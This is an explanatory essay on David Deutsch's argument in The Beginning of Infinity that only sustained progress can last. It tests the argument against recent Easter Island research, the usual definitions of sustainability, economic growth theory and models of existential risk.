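# David Deutsch on sustained progress and sustainability

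## What does Deutsch mean by saying that only progress can last?

David Deutsch is a British physicist at the University of Oxford and one of the founders of quantum computing, which uses quantum effects to carry out computations. His 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* is about what makes progress possible, primarily in science but also in politics, morality and art. In Chapter 17, "Unsustainable", he argues that only a society that keeps creating knowledge has a chance of lasting, because unforeseen problems will sooner or later defeat any society that settles into a fixed way of life, however prudent.

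The argument draws on a theory of knowledge that Deutsch takes largely from the philosopher Karl Popper. In this theory, people gain knowledge by guessing and then using experiment and criticism to weed out the bad guesses, not by absorbing it from experience. The aim is what Deutsch calls a *good explanation*, an account of how something works that is hard to change without losing its ability to explain. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because changing any detail would ruin it. A myth in which a goddess's grief causes winter is a bad one because a different goddess or a different grief would work as well. Even good explanations contain mistakes, and Deutsch expects people to keep finding and correcting them forever.

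Two slogans from chapter 3 follow from this. Deutsch says that "problems are inevitable", because knowledge will always be incomplete, and that "problems are soluble", meaning that the right knowledge would solve them. He supports the second slogan with a claim about physics, that for any change to the physical world, either the laws of nature forbid it or people could bring it about if they knew how. Chapter 9 turns this into the *principle of optimism*, which holds that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. This optimism is a belief that the best outcome is possible, and Deutsch told the radio host Ken Rose in October 2011 that he does not necessarily expect it (*2011-10-06 David Deutsch radio interview on "What Now" with Ken Rose*, transcribed by Jordan, 2011). People who blame their failures on missing knowledge have something to look for, and in his answer to Edge's *What Are You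 Optimistic About?* (2007), Deutsch wrote that how people explain their failures helps to decide whether they succeed.

Chapter 15 applies the theory to whole societies. A *static society* suppresses new ideas, so it changes too slowly for its members to notice. Deutsch gave *Der Spiegel* an example in *Ignoring the Possibility of Progress Is a Sure Method of Destroying Ourselves* (von Bredow and Grolle, 2022). Many traditional societies sacrificed their best food to the gods, and he said they would have killed anyone who suggested giving it to hungry children. In a *dynamic society*, ideas survive by withstanding criticism, so the society keeps changing. Deutsch thinks that ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence each began to form a dynamic society but lost it within a couple of generations, and that only the eighteenth-century Enlightenment has lasted. In a review also titled *The Beginning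 of Infinity*, the physicist Berry (2011) wondered where medieval Islamic science and earlier Indian mathematics would fit, since both made important discoveries centuries before Europeans did. Berry guesses that the brilliant individuals there lacked a critical mass of colleagues. If that is right, progress depends on how many such people there are and how much contact they have, as well as on a society's attitude to criticism.

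### The argument in steps

Chapter 17 proceeds mostly by stories and analogies. Put in order, the reasoning beneath them runs like this:

1. Every way of life contains errors. Knowledge is always incomplete, so the farming, medicine, customs and institutions that rest on it include mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.
2. Every way of life also meets problems that nobody foresaw. Some come from nature and some from the society's own habits. No strategy for managing resources can prevent them all, Deutsch writes on page 436, just as no political system provides only good leaders.
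3. Solving an unforeseen problem takes knowledge that the society does not yet have.
4. A society that keeps its way of life fixed cannot create that knowledge, because it suppresses the novelty and criticism from which knowledge comes. Eventually it meets a problem that it cannot solve, and it fails.
5. A society that does solve its problems cannot stay as it was. The solution changes how people live, and the new way of living brings new problems.
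6. A society therefore survives only by continuing to solve problems, each solution serving until the next problem arrives.
7. For that it needs a large research community, the wealth to pay for one and the technology to apply what it discovers, all of which Deutsch lists on page 437. It also needs institutions that are good at correcting mistakes, which on page 436 means getting rid of bad policies and leaders, replacing bad explanations and recovering from disasters.

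The process in steps 5 and 6 is *sustained progress*, an open-ended growth of knowledge and wealth in which each solution creates new problems that people then solve.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. If "fixed" means that a society creates no new knowledge, the step is close to true by definition, but no real society has been fixed in that way. When von Bredow and Grolle objected that even very static societies had made some progress, Deutsch agreed, and said that the change came too slowly for the people who enforced stability to notice it. So the claim has to be that a static society learns more slowly than dangerous problems arrive.

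So far, stasis has lasted much longer than progress. People lived in static societies for tens of thousands of years, whereas Deutsch told Rose that the present civilisation has kept up rapid progress for two or three centuries and is the first to manage more than two or three generations. To argue that stasis eventually fails, Deutsch cites other species. In an August 2011 interview on a Texas radio programme, which Jordan (2012) transcribed as *2011-08-29 David Deutsch radio interview on KERA's "Think" with Krys Boyd*, he pointed out that all the species most closely related to ours are extinct. He said that they died out precisely because they lived a sustainable lifestyle, the one to which evolution had adapted them. He offered no fossil evidence for that cause, and our own ancestors survived the same conditions with much the same habits. The extinctions show that a settled way of life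 doesn't guarantee survival, but not how soon it fails, so the case for "eventually" has to rest on the general reasoning in steps 1 to 3.

The steps also establish less than the whole chapter asserts. They show that progress is necessary for long-term survival, but not that it is sufficient or that it can continue forever. For the claim that it can continue forever, Deutsch relies on his earlier thesis that problems are soluble, which concerns what knowledge could do and doesn't cover when anyone will have it. He acknowledges this gap in chapter 17, where he writes that it would be a fallacy to expect that people will always solve problems in time to avert disaster.

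Deutsch's argument is compatible with saving things and preventing harm. When the presenter, Krys Boyd, asked whether he was recommending that people waste physical resources, he said no, and that the question was whether progress has an inherent limit. On page 437, he calls prevention and delaying tactics useful but only a minor part of a workable strategy, because sooner or later they will fail and people will have to cope with what follows. He objects to plans that rely on them alone. He told Boyd that sustainability is, ironically, a "hyper-optimistic" idea, because it assumes that people could find a way of life so safe that they would never need creativity again.

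### Two meanings of "sustain"

On page 421 Deutsch points out that "sustain" can mean either to provide people with what they need or to keep things from changing. He thinks these meanings are almost opposites, since preventing change is seldom what people need.

Deutsch illustrates the difference with two achievements. Suppose a society's way of life leads it to put up another giant statue. Afterwards everyone can live exactly as before, so the way of life is sustainable. Now suppose it leads people to invent a more efficient way of farming and to cure a disease that has been killing many children. The population rises because more children survive, and farming needs fewer workers. People cannot return to the old arrangement, because it depended on both the deaths and the labour. They have to live with their solution and work on the new problems it causes. Deutsch approves of a way of life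 that leads to such changes, and he calls it unsustainable because people cannot go on living as before.

Deutsch's real-world example is Britain. Its climate is far less hospitable than Easter Island's, and people long ago cut down most of its forests. Yet by Deutsch's figures it supports at least three times the population density that Easter Island had at its height, at an enormously higher standard of living. The knowledge that sustains people in Oxfordshire, in the sense of meeting their needs, does so by preventing each generation from living as the last one did.

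The statue half of the comparison doesn't quite fit the chapter's own history. On page 420 Deutsch says that the Easter Islanders moved their statues along specially built roads made from trees. If so, each statue used up timber, and the builders could not have gone on exactly as before for very long. The comparison works only if "way of life" means a society's ideas and routines, not its stock of materials. Building another statue leaves those ideas unchanged, whereas a cure changes them. Deutsch therefore uses "sustainability" to mean keeping a way of life unchanged indefinitely. This is much narrower than the usual policy meaning, which emphasizes meeting people's needs over time.

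### Easter Island on television

The ambiguity comes up in the chapter through two BBC television series, made a generation apart, whose presenters stood among the statues of Easter Island and drew opposite lessons. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and broadcaster, went there for *The Ascent of Man* (1973), a history of human discovery. David Attenborough, the naturalist, used the island in *The State of the Planet* (2000). Deutsch writes in his Nautilus essay, *Not Merely the Finest TV Documentary Series Ever Made*, that Attenborough, as controller of BBC2, had looked for a scientist to make a series like Bronowski's.

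Bronowski was struck by how alike the statues are. He compared them to "frozen frames in a film that is running down", and saw them as the marks of a civilisation that had never taken the first step towards rational knowledge. He thought the important question was why the islanders could not leave, rather than how they got there, which was by accident. Deutsch also asks why no other Polynesians, who traded with one another a great deal, followed to trade with the islanders, rob them or learn from them. His answer to both questions is that they did not know how. Fewer than half of the hundreds of statues reached their intended places, and according to what Deutsch reports as the prevailing theory, the islanders were building faster than ever just before they stopped for good. He takes this as the behaviour of a static society in trouble, whose people put more and more effort into the only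 response they had as disaster approached.

Attenborough told the story as a warning. In his account, the first settlers found a "miniature world" with ample resources and lived well. Their descendants eventually abandoned the old culture and toppled the statues, and by then the fertile island had become a barren desert. His moral was that people today are doing the same thing to the Earth and need to look after what they have. Deutsch classes this as a version of *Spaceship Earth*, the picture of the planet as a life-support system with limited supplies that people must conserve. He had already criticized that picture in chapter 3, where he observes that Oxfordshire in its natural state might kill him within hours, and that people built the life-support system it has now.

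Both presenters assume that the island's civilisation collapsed, but they differ over what needs explaining. Deutsch sides with Bronowski, while leaving open whether the islanders mismanaged their forests. If they did, he argues, the mistake needs no special explanation, since every society makes mistakes, but their failure to correct it does. His argument could therefore survive a good deal of historical revision, but it still depends on the civilisation having collapsed, which archaeologists dispute. His diagnosis is also a little circular. He says that the statues were all alike because the society was static, but their similarity is a large part of his evidence that it was static. An isolated people with few materials might carve similar statues for centuries and still be inventive about food or water.

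On page 428 Deutsch rejects Jared Diamond's account in *Guns, Germs and Steel*, which traces the success of Europeans to geography and to the plants and animals around them. Sparta and Athens did not differ in their genes, he writes, and no landscape caused the Enlightenment. He argues that the difference lay in what people thought, and that it takes knowledge to turn a landscape into resources. When a caller to Boyd's programme asked how technology could save people once companies had used up the Earth's finite resources, Deutsch replied that nobody knew pitchblende, an ore of uranium, was a resource until Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Any list of resources looks finite because it includes only what people know how to use at the time.

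### Colour television and a flood in 1902

The story of colour television best fits this view of resources. In the 1970s the red phosphor in colour sets, the coating that glows red on the screen, depended on the rare element europium. As Berry retells it, a colleague of Deutsch's concluded that society would divide into people who could afford colour television and people who could not, a dangerous split over a technology that nobody needed. Instead, engineers developed other kinds of colour display, including the liquid-crystal screens on computers. People also found uses for colour screens that the colleague had missed. Deutsch writes that the colleague had spent five minutes considering how well a colour set could do the existing job of a black-and-white one.

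Berry uses the story to explain a distinction that runs through the book. A *prediction* is a conclusion, drawn from present knowledge, about something that new knowledge will not affect. A *prophecy* is a claim to know an outcome that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. The colleague may have been right about europium, but he wrongly treated the supply of ideas for making a red dot on a screen as fixed too.

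One failed forecast proves little about forecasts of shortage in general, and Deutsch puts more weight on the view of people that he thinks lies behind them. The pessimistic view is that people are wasters who turn precious materials into useless coloured pictures. The optimistic view is that people solve problems, and that each solution brings the next problem. He grants on page 435 that the pessimistic view is true of static societies, where the statues really were the waste of resources that his colleague thought colour televisions were. For the optimist, though, "sustainability is the disease and people are the cure." Deutsch was once shocked by the predictions of Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. He stopped being shocked when he saw that they amounted to saying that people are doomed if they stop solving problems, which he entirely agrees with.

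In the chapter's other thought experiment, Deutsch supposes that the relevant physical quantities had been slightly different and that a climate disaster had struck in 1902 (p. 438). Carbon-dioxide emissions were already orders of magnitude above their level before the Enlightenment. Sea levels rise, harvests suffer and millions of people begin to die before anyone could have predicted the disaster or understood what was happening. It is too late to prevent it, so the great question of the day is how to cope.

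The world of 1902 would have coped badly. It had no computers and almost no atmospheric physicists, and all its physicists together were a small fraction of the number who now work on climate change. A sea wall for a low-lying island would have taken so many resources that only places with masses of cheap labour or exceptional wealth, such as the Netherlands, could have built one. An attempt to dig a canal through Panama had recently failed, and thousands of people had died. Deutsch says that almost any coastal country could afford sea defences today, and that they would give it decades to find something better. Physicists were a luxury in 1902, as colour televisions were in the 1970s. A society that had cut back on such luxuries to live within its means would have reduced its ability to recover.

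This is the chapter's best case for general wealth and for research not aimed at a particular danger, because it shows their value when nobody knows which problem is coming. As a historical parallel, Deutsch told von Bredow and Grolle that at the start of the Second World War no one foresaw that the properties of uranium could have any role in its outcome. But the emissions in the flood story came from industry, so a static society would not have faced this flood. Progress had caused the problem but had not yet gone far enough to solve it. Deutsch concludes that people should get through such periods as fast as they can. Someone else could read the same story and conclude that nineteenth-century industrialists took a large risk without knowing it, and that the world was lucky.

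### Deutsch keeps the word

Deutsch still uses the word "sustainable", but he applies it to progress. He told Boyd that sustainability was "a terrible mistake", and a few sentences later that "the only thing that's sustainable is actual progress." Chapter 17 says that progress is "sustainable, indefinitely", provided that people think and behave in the problem-solving and problem-creating way that Deutsch associates with the Enlightenment. The chapter ends, on page 441, with a warning that even aspiring to a sustainable lifestyle is dangerous, because it means aspiring to repeat today's mistakes forever. Deutsch instead proposes a journey in which each step is unsustainable until the next one redeems it. He hopes that if people choose this journey, the ascent of humankind will become "if not secure, then at least sustainable."

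Deutsch means that no particular way of life can last, but the process of replacing each one with a better one can. There is no contradiction as long as "sustainable" is applied to that process and not to any one way of life. "Sustained, not sustainable" is a handy summary of the chapter, but it doesn't reflect how Deutsch uses the words. He does speak of sustained progress, but he doesn't contrast "sustained" with "sustainable". Hackethal (2024), in *'Deutsch Explains' misquotes David Deutsch (4)*, quotes a sentence from the book about the moral values that permit sustained progress, and the Nautilus essay refers to 300 years of it. "Only progress is sustainable", the podcaster Arjun Khemani's title for part of a conversation with him (*David Deutsch*, 2024), is closer to his usage.

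Still, "sustained" describes the past three centuries of progress, while "sustainable, indefinitely" is a claim about what people could go on doing, which no record of that length could settle. The claim is also conditional. According to the sentence that Hackethal reproduces, sustained progress can be supported only by certain moral values, which the Enlightenment has begun to discover. So a dynamic society, too, has to preserve something, namely its habit of criticism, through every change that it brings about.

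## Do Easter Island and the usual meaning of sustainability support the contrast?

Berry lists Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, beside Sparta among the book's closed societies. The island works as an example for Deutsch only if its civilisation collapsed before Europeans arrived in 1722. In the best-known version of the collapse, which Diamond tells in *Easter's End*, the islanders wiped out their forest in a few centuries and their society descended into chaos and cannibalism. Capitalism Magazine's *Why Most Civilizations Fail, Part 3* (2026) still uses the island to illustrate Deutsch's ideas, contrasting it with Iceland, which supposedly thrived on worse land because its people had better ideas. Most of the recent research on the island is evidence against a collapse before Europeans arrived.

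### Genomes, gardens and a drought

In the collapse account, famine and war in the 1600s cut the population from about 15,000 to between 1,500 and 3,000. After a crash that size, the survivors' descendants would have less genetic variation, because a small group passes on fewer genetic variants. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for this loss in the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people probably lived after the supposed crash but were born before the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population. The team used patterns in their DNA to estimate how the breeding population had changed over 100 generations. The estimated population was smallest about 28 generations before these people were born, and grew steadily afterwards.

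Different histories can produce similar curves, so the team also simulated populations that went through a second crash. Simulations in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived did not match the real genomes, and the best match had no second crash. That rules out the traditional catastrophe, though perhaps not a milder fall of about a quarter. The genomes also provide no direct evidence about the forest. In the Science Media Centre's *No genomic evidence for ‘ecocide’ on Rapa Nui*, the geneticist Phillip Wilcox praised the work but objected that it did not use the islanders' oral histories.

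The same genomes are evidence against Bronowski's picture of people who arrived by accident and could not leave. About a tenth of the islanders' ancestry was Native American, and the team dates the mixing to about 1250–1430, probably after the island was settled. Someone had crossed at least 3,700 kilometres of ocean, though the genomes don't show who sailed in which direction. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say the island was settled during a period of purposeful exploration, and they attribute its later isolation to a shortage of wood for canoes.

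The highest population estimates rest partly on *rock gardens*, fields where the islanders spread or dug in stones to keep the soil moist and add minerals. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues trained a program on gardens that archaeologists had identified on the ground, then ran it on short-wave infrared satellite images of the whole island. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, against earlier estimates of 4.9 to 21.1. They calculated that the gardens could feed about 2,000 people on average, and added another 1,000 for fish and other crops. The total of about 3,000 matches what early European visitors reported.

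However, Davis and colleagues mistakenly calculated the headcounts from 760 hectares, when 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. With 76, the same method gives a total of about 300 people. Either the gardens covered ten times the stated area, which would put them back inside the earlier range, or most of the food came from somewhere else and the gardens did not limit the population. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how many people lived there, but better evidence of their ingenuity, which Davis emphasized in the Taipei Times (2024). In the same article, the anthropologist Seth Quintus said that scholars still dispute the peak population, though most put it below 20,000.

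The newest evidence comes from *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025), which used hydrogen isotopes in leaf waxes from two wetlands to reconstruct past rainfall. On Rapa Nui, years with more large storms bring rain with a smaller share of heavy hydrogen, and plants preserve the difference in their waxes. The waxes indicate a drought that began around 1550 and lasted more than a century, with 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year. The island now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year, and the 2010–2017 drought, which dried up one of its crater lakes, was a shortfall of about 370. The exact size of the older shortfall is uncertain because the team calculated it from a fairly loose relationship in modern rainfall (a correlation of −0.52).

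During this drought the islanders built fewer of the platforms on which the statues stood. They also began a new tradition, *tangata manu*, in which men won a chief's power through a ritual athletic contest. Previously, power had belonged to those who could trace their descent from the first settlers. Stein and colleagues write that the population stayed stable throughout, but they base this on earlier work, including the two 2024 studies.

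### The remaining case for a decline

Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, offer the strongest evidence on the other side. They added up 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 archaeological sites, on the assumption that more people leave more datable remains. The total falls twice before European contact, in about 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. They then tried to reproduce the curve with a standard model of population growth:

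N(t) = N(t−1) × exp( r × [1 − N(t−1)/K] )

Here N is the population, r is its maximum growth rate, K is the number of people the island can support, and each step lasts 30 years. With K fixed, the model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation. When K shrank with the palm forest or the climate, it accounted for about 90 per cent. Lima and colleagues conclude that a drying climate and the demand for farmland together reduced the population, and they treat deforestation as a result of that demand, not as the cause of the collapse.

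However, radiocarbon dates reflect how active people were as well as how many there were. Lima and colleagues note that their curve almost matches one that other archaeologists had drawn for monument building. They take this as support, but it could also mean that their dates partly track building, which would have slowed when the islanders lost interest in statues. A later modelling study, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), also combined radiocarbon dates with environmental records and found no collapse. A modest decline would fit both the genomes and Lima's curve, but the genomes rule out the loss of most of the population.

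### What the dispute costs Deutsch

The evidence from Easter Island weakens Deutsch's account less than Diamond's. *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025) argues that invasive rats did much of the damage to the island's forest by eating the palms' seeds. Deutsch can accept this, because he leaves open whether the islanders mismanaged the forest. But he also writes that their civilisation collapsed because it was static, and it is now doubtful both that it collapsed and that it was static.

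The genomes are strong evidence against the claim that Easter Island "collapsed" if that means most of its people died. The claim is true if it means only that the statue culture ended, but that ending could equally have been the correction of a mistake. During a long drought, the islanders cut back on a kind of building that took enormous resources and changed how they chose their chiefs. Deutsch himself judges a society by how well it gets rid of bad policies and leaders.

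Deutsch could reply that one set of rituals had merely replaced another, and that nobody knows whether open criticism played any part in the change. *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* (2025) dates the statues to between the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries, a very long time to keep making such similar objects. But the same people took up rock gardening, so their society was "static" only to a degree, and calling it static is a much weaker explanation of anything that happened to them.

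The collapse that certainly happened fits Deutsch's general argument better. Smallpox followed the slave raids, and the population fell to about 110, according to Moreno-Mayar and colleagues. The islanders could not have foreseen either disaster, and physicians elsewhere had known how to vaccinate against smallpox since the 1790s. But the main cause was other people's violence, and a few thousand islanders would have been vulnerable to it no matter how open to criticism they were. Chapter 17 therefore loses its one detailed example of a society that failed because it was static, which leaves its argument about unforeseen problems with less historical support.

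### What most people mean by "sustainable"

*Our Common Future* (1987), the report of a United Nations commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, gives the usual definition of sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". This definition uses "sustain" in the sense of providing for people, and it doesn't require anyone's way of life to stay the same. The commission called for more economic growth, especially in poor countries, and said that the limits to growth depend on technology and social organisation. Deutsch's criticism of keeping things unchanged therefore barely applies to this definition.

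Economists disagree about what people owe to future generations. Under *weak sustainability*, made capital such as machines, buildings and know-how may replace natural capital such as forests and ores, as long as the total value does not fall. The classic method, John Hartwick's 1977 rule, is to invest the profits from using up a resource in something that will go on producing. Under *strong sustainability*, some natural capital has no substitute, so people must preserve it no matter how rich they become in other ways.

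Rapa Nui's palms show where Deutsch's criticism applies. The forest protected the soil and supplied wild food and wood for canoes. After the islanders cleared it, rock gardens partly replaced its protection of the soil, and crops replaced some of the food. The exchange was acceptable by the weak standard if the gardens and fields were worth at least as much as the forest, but it was unacceptable by the strong standard because nothing on the island could replace the canoe wood and the palm species died out.

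Deutsch's criticism applies to a rule that would have kept every palm so that people could go on living as the first settlers had. It also applies to strong sustainability wherever "no substitute" means only that nobody has thought of one yet. Canoe wood was irreplaceable to the Rapanui, but it is not to people who can make steel. Weak sustainability lets people trade a forest for better knowledge, much as Deutsch recommends, so the criticism applies to its accounting but not its aim. Adding up the total requires pricing resources whose future uses depend on ideas that nobody has had. Before Becquerel discovered radioactivity, an accountant would have valued uranium ore at next to nothing.

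The extinct palm is the hardest case for Deutsch. Later inventors can replace what the tree did for people, but they cannot recover its genome if nobody kept it. Deutsch holds that genes contain knowledge created by evolution, so by his own theory an extinction can destroy knowledge as well as a resource. Advocates of strong sustainability are therefore right to treat that loss differently from the loss of timber.

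### Sustained growth and the 2025 economics prize

*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025) describes an award to three people who study something close to Deutsch's sustained progress. Half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction, in which new products keep driving out old ones. In their theory, growth can last even though no firm's lead does, which is roughly how Deutsch thinks progress can last even though no way of life does.

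Mokyr and Deutsch agree on much. In the Stockholm School of Economics' *Nobel insights on growth*, the economist Anna Dreber Almenberg explains that before the Industrial Revolution people often knew that something worked but not why, and that the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution changed this. Knowing why is what Deutsch calls having a good explanation. This distinction explains Rapa Nui better than "static" does. Farmers can discover by trial that stones help sweet potatoes grow, but without knowing why, they have little to guide them to the next improvement.

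Mokyr gives more weight than Deutsch to craftsmen who could build what scientists described, and to whether people who stand to lose from a new technique can block it. A tradition of criticism provides neither the craftsmen's skills nor a political settlement with those people. Nobel Prize Outreach (2025) therefore stresses support for people hurt by creative destruction, and quotes John Hassler, chair of the prize committee, warning that societies could "fall back into stagnation".

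Scienceline reports that the committee also wrote, "Sustained growth is not synonymous with sustainable growth". Deutsch doesn't make this distinction. For the committee, growth can last for two centuries and still do damage that makes it unsustainable, so "sustainable" is the higher standard. The committee accepts that the side effects of innovation can prompt further solutions, which is close to Deutsch's view, but adds that well-designed policies are still essential. Deutsch doesn't think solutions arrive by themselves either, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how far governments should steer the search for them.

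### Can growth outrun physics?

Tom Murphy, a physicist who writes the blog *Do the Math*, has a more basic objection to endless growth. If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, it multiplies by ten every century. People now use about 19 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, or 6,300 times as much. At that growth rate, human energy use would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years. Nearly all energy ends up as heat, whatever its source, so within another few decades the planet's surface would be hot enough to boil water. More efficient machines would not help, because the calculation concerns total energy use.

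Moving into space would only postpone the problem, since at the same growth rate people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. In Do the Math's *Unsustainable Goose Chases* (2024), Murphy writes that people probably won't get energy on Mars, because a permanent settlement there is extremely unlikely.

The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns energy, and Deutsch's claim is about knowledge and wealth. He defines wealth as the range of physical changes that people can bring about. That range can widen without people making every change at once. A better explanation may also let them do the same job with less, as engineers did when they found ways to make colour screens without europium. And "open-ended" doesn't have to mean growth by a fixed percentage every year.

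Murphy disagrees with economists who expect total spending to keep growing while energy use stays level. He argues that energy's share of the economy would have to shrink towards nothing. If energy takes a tenth of spending today and everything else doubles ten times, its share falls to about a hundredth of one per cent. He finds it absurd that something everyone needs to stay alive could become that cheap. This is a serious problem for a forecast of perpetual economic growth, but less of one for Deutsch, who needs people to keep solving problems but doesn't need the money value of their solutions to double at a steady rate.

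Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, thinks that stagnation is a greater danger than depletion. People have usually replaced scarce resources before they ran out. In the nineteenth century farmers relied on guano and nitrates from South America, and early in the twentieth chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. A shortage of new ideas could stop such replacements. Research seems to need ever more people to keep up the same pace of improvement, and population growth, which has helped to supply them, is slowing.

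Crawford's argument works best for things that people buy and sell. As guano grew scarce, anyone who could make a substitute stood to get rich. But a wild palm has no owner to raise the price as the last seeds disappear, and factories can emit carbon dioxide for free unless a government charges them. In such cases, depletion can become severe before anyone has much reason to invent a replacement.

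## What if a disaster comes before its solution?

Deutsch says that problems are soluble, but he sets no deadline for solving them. Physicians had known how to prevent smallpox for more than sixty years when it reached Rapa Nui, but their knowledge did not help the islanders. Deutsch accepts in chapters 9 and 17 of *The Beginning of Infinity* that solutions can come too late. He writes on page 212, in a passage that Kagach quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". He adds that for any evil, either the laws of physics forbid eliminating it in the given time with the available resources, or there is a way to do it.

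A rescue can be physically impossible this week but possible next century. Suppose astronomers discover that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in seven days. Deflecting asteroids breaks no law of nature, but deflecting this one with existing rockets may be impossible. Even if there is a way, somebody has to find it. On page 214 Deutsch compares saving civilisation to mathematics, where "hard" doesn't mean "unlikely to be solved", because mathematicians solve hard problems all the time. But mathematicians who fail can usually leave the problem to their successors, and a civilisation facing an asteroid may not have that option.

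A late solution is still worth having for most disasters. Deutsch's flood of 1902 kills millions of people, but the survivors can build sea walls. He considers prevention and delay useful but only a minor part of a strategy, which suits such cases because people cannot prevent everything and will always need the ability to recover. After an *unrecoverable disaster*, such as extinction, nobody remains to correct the mistake. Wealth and research can help only beforehand, by making the disaster less likely. That is prevention, so prevention is not a minor part of the strategy for these disasters. Deutsch could fairly reply that nobody can list all the dangers in advance, so general knowledge may prevent more of them than plans against particular ones. Prevention would still be the main task, but general knowledge might be the best way to do it.

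### How fast does the risk have to fall?

Let p_t be the chance of an unrecoverable disaster in century t, given that people have survived until then. The chance of surviving n centuries is

S(n) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

and the chance of lasting forever is the limit of S(n) as n grows. If every p_t is below 1, that limit is above zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is finite. To see why, note that 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), so S(n) is never more than e raised to minus the sum of the risks. A sum that grows without limit therefore drives survival to zero. If the sum is finite, there comes a century after which all the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of getting through all of those is more than a half, and the earlier centuries only multiply it by some number above zero.

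Three possible futures, all starting with a 1 per cent risk, turn out very differently:

| Risk in century t | Survival after 100 centuries | After 10,000 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | effectively 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by t | 95% | 91% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A falling risk is not enough to give a chance of lasting forever. If the risk in century t is 1 per cent divided by t, it falls every century, but the chance of surviving forever is still zero. The chance of surviving to a given century falls very slowly, though, and would still be 82 per cent after 138 million centuries, about the present age of the universe. For anyone planning on a human scale, whether the risk falls at all matters much more than whether the risks add up to a finite total.

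Deutsch expects people to face unforeseen problems forever. If those problems carry even a tiny fixed chance of killing everyone each century, a dynamic society is as certain to end as a static one. The progress he hopes for can continue indefinitely only if it also makes people safer quickly enough.

### When does faster growth make people safer?

Two economists have modeled whether progress reduces the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version and summed up its message as "it is growth that leads to safety" (Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the model more fully.

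Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with *state risk*, the danger from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. In their model, the world moves through a series of technology levels, each with its own yearly risk, and the total risk at a level is the yearly risk multiplied by the years people spend there. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level. If the total risk over all levels is finite, speeding up lowers it. If it is infinite, a temporary burst of growth makes no difference, because disaster is certain anyway. A permanent halt also makes disaster certain, because the yearly risk at that level continues forever. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

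This spells out the "eventually" in Deutsch's argument against settling down. The argument applies much better to the present than to the Stone Age. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. At that rate, people without dangerous technology would have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000 years. The yearly risk they assume for human-made catastrophe today is 0.1 per cent, nearly 900 times as high. A static society may fail long before humanity dies out, but as far as extinction is concerned, the strongest reason not to stop now is that progress has already put people in danger.

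The basic model also assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly risk is A × x, where A is the level of dangerous technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve on their own schedule. If A grows as (1 + t)^k with k below 1, the total risk is finite. An acceleration that pushes k above 1 makes the total infinite and reduces the chance of lasting forever to zero. This can happen even if every danger is soluble and safety improves without end, because dangerous knowledge grows too fast relative to protective knowledge.

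In their main model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, rather than following a fixed schedule. The planner might ban risky processes, for example, or spend money on pandemic detection. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they buy more safety. Risk first rises and then falls, which the economists call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. Lasting forever is possible only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough, which in the model means that a parameter, γ, must be above 1. At exactly 1, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the middle row of the table, and the probability of survival still tends to zero. Below 1, disaster is certain and faster growth can bring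 it sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival from today if γ is 1.5 and growth is 2 per cent a year. A sudden leap forward of ten years would add about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values to make the illustration clear, so neither number is a forecast. The calculation is awkward for the idea that sustained progress is enough, because it shows that progress could continue forever and still be too slow. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, then with these values k would have to exceed 5 for people to have any chance of lasting forever.

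In this model, the share of potential consumption that people give up for safety rises towards 100 per cent, but total wealth grows so fast that they still consume more every year. Some of that sacrifice would fund research that Deutsch would welcome as new knowledge, but some of it consists of not using dangerous technology.

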